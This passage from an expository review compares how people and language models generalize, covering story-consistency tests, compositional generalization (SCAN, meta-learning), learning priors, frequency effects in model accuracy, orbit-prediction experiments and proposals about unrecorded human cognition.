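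The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to a story's length, so each new page was about as likely to contain an error as the one before. If every pair of facts were equally likely to clash, a story twice as long would have about four times as many errors. Growth was slower than that because either the models kept track of most earlier facts as the story got longer, or new pages referred back to only a few of them.

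### Interactive stories

A model writing alone can avoid situations it would find hard to keep straight, but not in an interactive story, where a player decides what the main character does next. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 stories based on film plots. One model narrated, and another played a character who tried to rush ahead or break the plot. In *Iron Man*, for example, the player might announce at the start that he is flying away in armour he has not yet built.

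An automatic checker kept lists of established facts and plot rules, such as "the betrayal occurs after the alliance is formed". The story ended as soon as the narrator contradicted a fact, broke a rule or ignored what the player had done. GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its stories lasted 20 turns. The requirement is strict, since even a narrator with a 96% chance of avoiding errors on each turn would reach 20 turns about 44% of the time.

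Models that lasted longer did not necessarily tell more of the story. GPT-5.2 averaged 33 turns and got through 10% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 16 turns and got through 15%. A model can avoid contradictions by making very little happen in the story.

For the human comparison, one author narrated one story, *Iron Man*. In one session, the author handled 19 hostile moves and completed all 13 steps of the plot. In another, the author kept going for 100 turns without an error. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns in the same story but completed only one step. The author's two sessions show that a person can do the task, but not how often people would succeed across 100 stories.

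Two further tests used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker narrator. One added a memory system that summarizes earlier events, and the other replaced the hostile player with a cooperative one. Ma and colleagues report that 60% of stories ended with a contradicted fact under the original conditions, 59% with the memory system and 56% with the cooperative player. Stories lasted longer under the new conditions, so contradictions per turn fell much more than these percentages suggest. The table shows the total number of turns divided by the number of errors of each type.

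| | Turns per contradicted fact | Turns per broken plot rule | Turns per ignored action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile player | 37 | 85 | 170 |
| Hostile player, memory system | 51 | 751 | 79 |
| Cooperative player | 82 | 512 | 256 |

With a cooperative player, the narrator contradicted facts less than half as often per turn, so pressure from the player caused much of the original difficulty. The memory system almost stopped the narrator from breaking plot rules, though the figure of 751 is based on only four cases. But it also doubled the rate at which the narrator ignored the player, possibly because the summaries left out what the player had just done.

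### Planning a plot

Models can also fail to write a coherent story because the plot does not work. In *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, Wang and Kreminski (2025) asked models for a list of actions that led to a required ending, rather than prose. A program then checked the list against three standards from earlier research on story generation.

The first is causal soundness, which requires that each action be possible when it happens. If action $a_1$ makes a condition $p$ true and a later action $a_2$ needs $p$, the two form a causal link:

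$$a_1 \xrightarrow{\;p\;} a_2$$

In the dragon's tale, $a_1$ is the brothers waking the dragon, $p$ is "the dragon is awake", and $a_2$ is the chase. The faulty summary fails this check because nothing in it makes $p$ true.

The second standard, which concerns motives, is that every deliberate action must belong to a series of steps one character takes towards a goal. An earlier event must give the character the goal, each step must lead causally to the final step, and the final step must achieve the goal. If the prince has stolen the dragon's gold, the dragon can chase him, catch him and take the gold back, and these steps form such a series. If the dragon instead gave the prince more gold because the required ending has the prince rich, the plot could be causally sound, but the dragon would have no reason of its own to act that way.

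The third standard is conflict, in which one character's plan would break a causal link in another's. If a princess plans to sing the dragon back to sleep before he reaches the prince, her song would make $p$ false. The two plans cannot both succeed, so the list has to mark at least one of the conflicting actions as intended but never carried out.

Wang and Kreminski found that GPT-4-level models could produce causally sound plots in small story worlds. Character motives and conflict were harder and required reasoning models. Many planning problems require only that the actions work, and a model that can solve them may still produce characters who act only to serve the plot.

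### Story features inside a model

A model's internal activity is another kind of evidence about whether it has learned anything general about stories. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues examined three fairly small models using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many separate features. They picked out the features that were more active on texts with prominent characters, a clear order of events and a vivid setting.

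In Llama-3.1-8B, 1,211 features met this standard, or 0.1% of the total. Switching them off lowered ratings of the model's stories by 1.0 to 1.5 points on five-point scales, while switching off the same number of random features lowered them by about 0.1. When the researchers switched off the features most closely tied to characters and asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the model gave repair instructions instead.

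The features also matter for following stories. When Llama chose the right ending for a four-sentence story in English, switching them off lowered its accuracy by 6.4 percentage points more than switching off random features did. Its accuracy on science questions did not fall in the same way. In Gemma-2-2B, the drop on story endings was 9.1 points.

The match with narrative theory is partial. Switching off the character features disrupted the order of events more than switching off the event features did, and many feature descriptions mention only punctuation. These results also don't show that a model keeps track of a particular story. A feature that helps a model write story-like text could be active whether the dragon is asleep or awake. Liu and colleagues cite work by De Langis and colleagues that detected incoherence in a story from a model's internal activity, which is closer to what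 noticing a continuity error requires.

### Length, tracking or understanding?

A model that makes mistakes with a long story may have trouble with the amount of text, lose track of who is where, or misunderstand why the characters act. Most of these tests can't distinguish these causes, because longer stories usually also have more events and characters.

Length can't be the whole problem, because the models in FlawedFictions misread bluffs and fairy-tale magic even in stories of about 700 words, which suggests a failure of understanding. They performed close to chance on the longer tales, but that result is harder to explain because those tales had both more text and more facts to track. Ma and colleagues' test with the memory system comes closest to isolating tracking. Better records helped GPT-4o-mini keep to the plot but didn't help it respond to the player, so keeping track of the plot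 was only part of its difficulty.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by varying a story's length independently of how much the reader has to track. Adding long descriptions of the weather would make the story longer without adding anything to track. Having the characters move around twice as often, in the same number of words, would give the reader more to track. If accuracy fell only when the descriptions were added, the problem would be the amount of text, and if it fell only when the characters moved more, the problem would be tracking.

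To test a model's understanding, researchers would need to give it an accurate list, after each scene, of where everyone is and what has happened. If the model then found a planted error it had missed without the list, it had probably lost track of the story before. If it still mistook a liar's kindness for a contradiction, it would be misreading the character. People should take the same tests, with and without the list. Their errors came mostly from overlooking details, so the list might help them more than it helps the models.

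## Why people and machines might generalize differently

Researchers have proposed explanations for why people and models go wrong in different ways, based on how people combine familiar ideas, what people already know, what networks learn to predict, and which mental processes leave no trace in training data. Several could be true at once. Each implies predictions, and some of those have already failed.

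### Combining familiar parts

Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog". Philosophers call this systematicity, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others made of the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used it to argue that neural networks are poor models of the mind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

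1. Human thought is systematic.
2. A mind that builds its thoughts from symbols would be systematic, because the same symbols and rules produce both thoughts about the dog and the cat.
3. Neural networks associate inputs with outputs and have no such symbols.
4. So a network either fails to explain systematic thought or explains it only by implementing a system of symbols.

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the conclusion as a dilemma. A network that can't explain systematic thought is an inadequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing symbols is no alternative to the symbolic theory.

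Some critics replied that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the claim about networks, pointing out that researchers had already tried many times to give networks structured representations.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the dispute with SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands into actions. "Jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times. SCAN combines 13 words into 20,910 commands. When the researchers trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy.

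The networks did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network got only 20.8% right on commands that needed 24 or more. Its score rose to 60.2% when it was told the correct length of each answer, so stopping too early was only part of the problem. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that networks also did very poorly when they had learned a word by itself and then had to combine it with other words. For example, a network could learn "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" but fail on "jump twice".

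*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. In the "jump" test, if "jump" appears only alone in training, the data fit both the rule that "jump" combines like "walk" and the rule that "jump" is always a complete command. English speakers prefer the first rule because they know how verbs work, but the networks had no other language to learn this from.

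### Learning to combine through practice

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave a standard transformer, with about 1.4 million weights and no added symbolic parts, practice at learning new words. They trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented grammar. In each task, the network received example instructions with their answers and had to work out the answers to new instructions. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network has to become good at learning new tasks and can't just memorize one.

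People and the network then attempted the same new language, whose answers were rows of coloured circles. "Dax" meant red and "lug" meant blue. "Fep" meant that the previous colour appeared three times in total, and "kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after. So "lug fep kiki dax" meant one red circle followed by three blue ones. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and answered 10 new instructions. The table gives percentages.

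| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Errors that gave one circle per word | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3 | 13.8 |

The similarity in errors is less impressive than the similarity in accuracy, because Lake and Baroni mixed these kinds of mistakes into the training answers at about the human rate. The network from the best of ten training runs made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer.

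The experiment weakens the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to be systematic. It supports the claim that people are systematic, since most of their answers followed the rules exactly. It doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the network might have learned to implement something like a system of symbols during training, and we can't tell from its answers alone whether it did.

This kind of practice has limits. On the "jump" part of SCAN, a transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the commands wrong, while one with meta-learning got only 0.22% wrong. But on SCAN's longer commands, the meta-learning network failed every time. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when the new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the particular words are new. They acknowledge that children don't learn from thousands of invented grammars, though children do get better at learning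 words as they grow up.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes another human-like effect of meta-learning. After practice on many tasks, a network could apply rules to combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### What a learner assumes beforehand

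The second explanation is that people need fewer examples because they start with better assumptions. A person who assumes that "jump" works like "walk", for instance, is using prior knowledge. The argument is that examples alone never determine the rule, so a learner must favour some rules in advance, and that the rules people favour suit the tasks they face.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, makes the need for assumptions precise. In the summary by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, no learning algorithm does better than another on average if any function could have generated the data. For questions with yes-or-no answers, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all possible ways to label the inputs, and let $\operatorname{err}_{\text{new}}(A,f)$ be the error rate of learner $A$ on inputs it has not met when the true labelling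 is $f$. Then for every learner

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\operatorname{err}_{\text{new}}(A,f)=\frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the shopper has opened twelve avocados and predicts that the thirteenth is ripe. Every labelling of the avocados as ripe or unripe that makes her right can be paired with one that differs only on the thirteenth and makes her wrong. She is therefore right in exactly half of the possible labellings, and so is someone who predicts the opposite.

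The theorem applies to people as much as to networks, so it gives no reason to expect people to generalize better. It shows only that a successful learner's assumptions must fit the world it works in. Human assumptions may fit because of evolution and experience, but a network trained on data from the same world could acquire suitable assumptions too.

Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths described one useful assumption in 2001, the size principle. If someone draws examples at random from a set, a small set that contains them all explains them better than a large one. For a hypothesis $h$ that covers $|h|$ numbers, the probability of $n$ independent examples that all belong to it is

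$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, drawn from a set of numbers up to 100. There are six powers of two in that range, starting from 2, and fifty even numbers. The four examples are therefore $(50/6)^4$, or about 4,800, times as likely if the set is the powers of two than if it is the even numbers. After the first example alone, the ratio was only about 8 to 1. Someone who initially thought even numbers were a hundred times more likely would still end up favouring powers of two by about 48 to 1.

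The size principle must also be combined with prior knowledge. The set containing only 2, 8, 16 and 64 is smaller than the set of powers of two, so the principle favours it by $(6/4)^4$, or about 5 to 1. People reject it because it seems arbitrary, so they must have considered it very unlikely before seeing the examples. The principle also depends on how the examples are chosen. If the learner picks the numbers and a teacher only says whether each one belongs, all four answers would be yes under either powers of two or even numbers, so the examples favour neither.

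Lake and Baroni's second experiment shows people using such assumptions. They asked 29 people to guess the meanings of seven instructions in an invented language, without any examples. Seventeen of them used one circle for each word, put the circles in the same order as the words, and gave a different answer for each instruction. A network trained on people's answers produced this pattern in 65% of its attempts.

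People's assumptions are therefore real and widely shared, but a network can learn them. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* explains that ordinary deep learning starts with only weak preferences among rules and needs implausibly large amounts of data to compensate. Training on many related tasks gives the network the equivalent of prior knowledge about the next one. On this account, a network that needs a million examples may lack earlier experience, much as the "jump" networks did.

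### Trained to predict text

The third explanation concerns what training rewards. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compare language models to the human spine, which evolved for walking on four legs and gives people back pain because they walk on two. Similarly, a language model learns to predict words in internet text, and this training may still affect it when people use it for something else. They infer that a model should do better when the task or the answer is common in that text, even if only one answer is correct and its frequency is irrelevant.

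Decoding a cipher is a good test. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of one "cat" becomes "dbu". Only one message fits the coded text. But a model that estimates probabilities in effect combines two considerations:

$$P(\text{message}\mid\text{code})\propto P(\text{code}\mid\text{message})\,P(\text{message})$$

If the model decoded perfectly, it would give the coded text zero probability under every wrong message, and how common each message is would make no difference. Suppose instead that its decoding of the letters is slightly uncertain, so that it gives the coded text a probability of 0.9 if the true message is an odd sentence and 0.1 if it is a similar but ordinary one. If the ordinary sentence is 20 times as common, the odds will favour it by $0.1\times20$ to $0.9\times1$, or about 2.2 to 1, and the model will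 get the answer wrong.

GPT-4 showed the expected pattern. The cipher figures come from the 2023 preprint, and the others come from the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024).

| GPT-4's task | What varied | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
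| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |

McCoy and colleagues claim only that models find one kind of case harder than another, not that they are incapable of the harder one. This claim is easier to defend because a better prompt may raise scores on both kinds without removing the difference.

Reasoning models are a natural test because reinforcement learning trains them to give right answers as well as probable text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tasks with a preview of OpenAI's o1. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared in several cases. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. But the difference returned when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began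 with "i", and o1 was much better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy. On the cipher, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. o1 also tended to use more tokens on improbable answers, but this is weaker evidence of a difference from people, who also take longer on unfamiliar work.

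### Orbits without forces

Predicting something well does not always require understanding its cause. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them accurately. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the planet and the sun, which also applied to problems other than orbits:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits takes the same step. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were nearly perfect. Then they fine-tuned it on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. A network that had learned something like Newton's mechanics should be able to do this easily.

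The network predicted forces poorly. The researchers also used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions of the force's size. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three left out distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

One objection is that a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's mass, so no learner could work out the mass, and hence the force, from the path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this objection by supplying two true values from each test system. In the test on our solar system, they also scaled the forces so that mass made no difference, but the network still did badly. It also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with more similar masses.

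In experiments with the board game Othello, networks trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal moves. But when researchers fine-tuned them on new questions, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. To predict the next move, a network needs to know which moves are legal but not always where every piece is. This is good evidence that the training objective shapes what a network learns. Training on moves still helped, raising a transformer's accuracy at telling which side had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

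A small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor results. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit and ten true forces, and had to supply the remaining forces. The models were not told that these values were forces, so they had to recognize a physical law from unlabelled data. Many people who know Newton's law would probably fail at this too.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the transformer's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with a separate token for each, so the network had to learn from data which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate positions needed to work out distances. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

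They also shortened the stretch of the orbit available to the network. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position follows from its last two positions and its acceleration:

$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\mathbf{r}(t)-\mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t)-\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}(t)}{|\mathbf{r}(t)|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The last term is the effect of gravity from a sun of mass $M$. A network given a long record of positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did. This is harder with only the last few positions, and Liu and colleagues found that a network limited to those came to represent the gravitational force.

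Both kinds of network learned to predict the next position, so the objective alone did not determine whether they found the force. However, the new experiments used an easier problem, with a single planet and a sun whose mass and position never changed. The researchers also knew that recent positions were enough to predict the next one, which is part of what Newton discovered. Their result therefore also supports the account based on prior knowledge, since a general assumption about time changed which law the network learned.

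### Thinking that leaves no record

The fourth explanation is that training data show what people did but not how they thought. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, propose this in a paper that first appeared in March and that they revised in August. Griffiths also worked on the size principle and on the "embers" experiments, so supporters of one explanation need not reject the others. The argument has four steps:

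1. Human behaviour depends on mental processes that are hard to infer from the behaviour itself.
2. The text and images used in training are mostly records of behaviour.
3. Models therefore learn these processes poorly.
4. Developers' tests mostly ignore the same processes, so the weaknesses often escape notice.

Two of the processes are metacognition, which means monitoring and correcting one's own thinking, and cognitive flexibility, which means changing strategy when the old one stops working. A finished essay rarely shows the paragraphs its author abandoned or how she noticed they weren't working.

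Mineault and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to write an app with three chess positions in which the player can win in one move. The models wrote complicated working code but often included impossible positions, such as one in which Black is already in check on White's turn. The models could have checked the positions with standard chess software. When the researchers pointed out the failures to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it did not change its approach. The example illustrates the proposal but is weak evidence for it, because a model may fail to check its work for many reasons. The researchers expect that newer models may fix this fault.

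Mineault and colleagues' broader evidence comes from long tasks. If a model completes each of a task's $n$ steps with probability $p$, it completes the whole task with probability $p^n$. With this constant risk of failure, the longest tasks a model completes 80% of the time are $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, times as long as those it completes half the time. A lower ratio means that success declines more slowly as tasks get longer. The ratio is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and about 0.04 for people. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people notice and correct their mistakes better than models do.

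The human ratio could also come from differences between people. Suppose half the people in a group can do the tasks at any length and the other half can't do them at all. The group's success curve is then flat, at 50% for both short and long tasks, even though nobody has recovered from a mistake. Models have also improved while their ratio hardly changed. The length of task they complete half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

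Mineault and colleagues propose training models on eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud, brain activity, and the hidden quantities in psychologists' models of behaviour. They suggest starting with about 500 hours of data and say the idea still needs to be tested in experiments.

### Closing gaps without copying people

Many gaps between people and machines have narrowed without such recordings. The opposing view is that more data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning will close the remaining gaps, so developers don't need to identify and copy what people do.

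*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a simple experiment in which a transformer had to say whether a string of 50 zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so a network can't get far by looking for typical patterns. The training data mixed short answers with long ones that worked through the problem in steps. The transformer learned the task much better when reinforcement learning followed next-token prediction than with prediction alone. This is likely because step-by-step answers are more often right, so rewarding correct answers makes step-by-step ones more common.

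Reinforcement learning may produce something like metacognition. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing a few of the earlier model's tokens with the later model's choices made its answers more accurate. Inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule made those words far more frequent but did not have the same effect. The paper raises the possibility that training improves a model's ability to recognize when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, a model can learn to monitor its work from rewards for correct answers, without any record of how people do it. But many of the useful replacements had nothing to do with checking, and the paper did not test this explanation directly.

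Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning often brings out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. The researchers let the original model try each problem 64 times and concluded that training had mainly made successful solutions more likely, and had not created new ones. Short training mostly improved the format of answers, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. This can still be a large improvement for users, since a model that succeeds once in 64 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

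The opposing view is more convincing as a forecast of scores than as a claim about mechanisms. A network that practises many small tasks or learns to correct itself may develop a process that resembles a human one, without anyone copying it from people. Part of a higher score may also come from practice on similar tasks, as with ARC-AGI-3.

### Which predictions have failed

The table gives predictions that follow from each explanation, including some stronger than its supporters would make today.

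| Explanation | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Networks without built-in symbols can't combine new words as well as people | Failed on short invented instructions in 2023 |
| Composition | Practice with new words is not enough for longer commands | Held on SCAN, but the network handled somewhat longer answers in the invented language |
| Prior knowledge | Practice on related tasks reduces the number of examples a network needs | Held in the 2023 experiments |
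| Prior knowledge | Designers must build human assumptions into a network | Failed, since the 2023 network learned them |
| Training objective | Models do worse on rare versions of a task | Failed for o1 on several easy tasks, held on harder ones |
| Training objective | Models do worse when the right answer is improbable | Held for GPT-4 and o1 |
| Missing processes | Models remain poor at finding unfamiliar rules | Failed on ARC's grid puzzles by 2026 |
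| Missing processes | Models' success declines faster than people's as tasks get longer | Held up to Mythos, though the cause is uncertain |
| More training | Longer reasoning steadily closes the gaps | Failed for "some" and "or", where it made most models more literal |

Models' improvement on ARC counts against the missing-process proposal, because Mineault and colleagues cite those puzzles as evidence that models lack flexibility. It is not decisive, because developers may have paid experts to write down how they think. If so, the models improved partly through the method the proposal recommends.

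The explanations are best tested where their predictions differ. If training on text leaves a lasting mark, even the newest reasoning models should decode improbable sentences less accurately than probable ones. If reinforcement learning can remove the effect, this gap in accuracy should shrink towards zero, even on ciphers hard enough to cause mistakes. People would need to take the same test, because a person who is unsure of a few letters will also guess the more familiar sentence.
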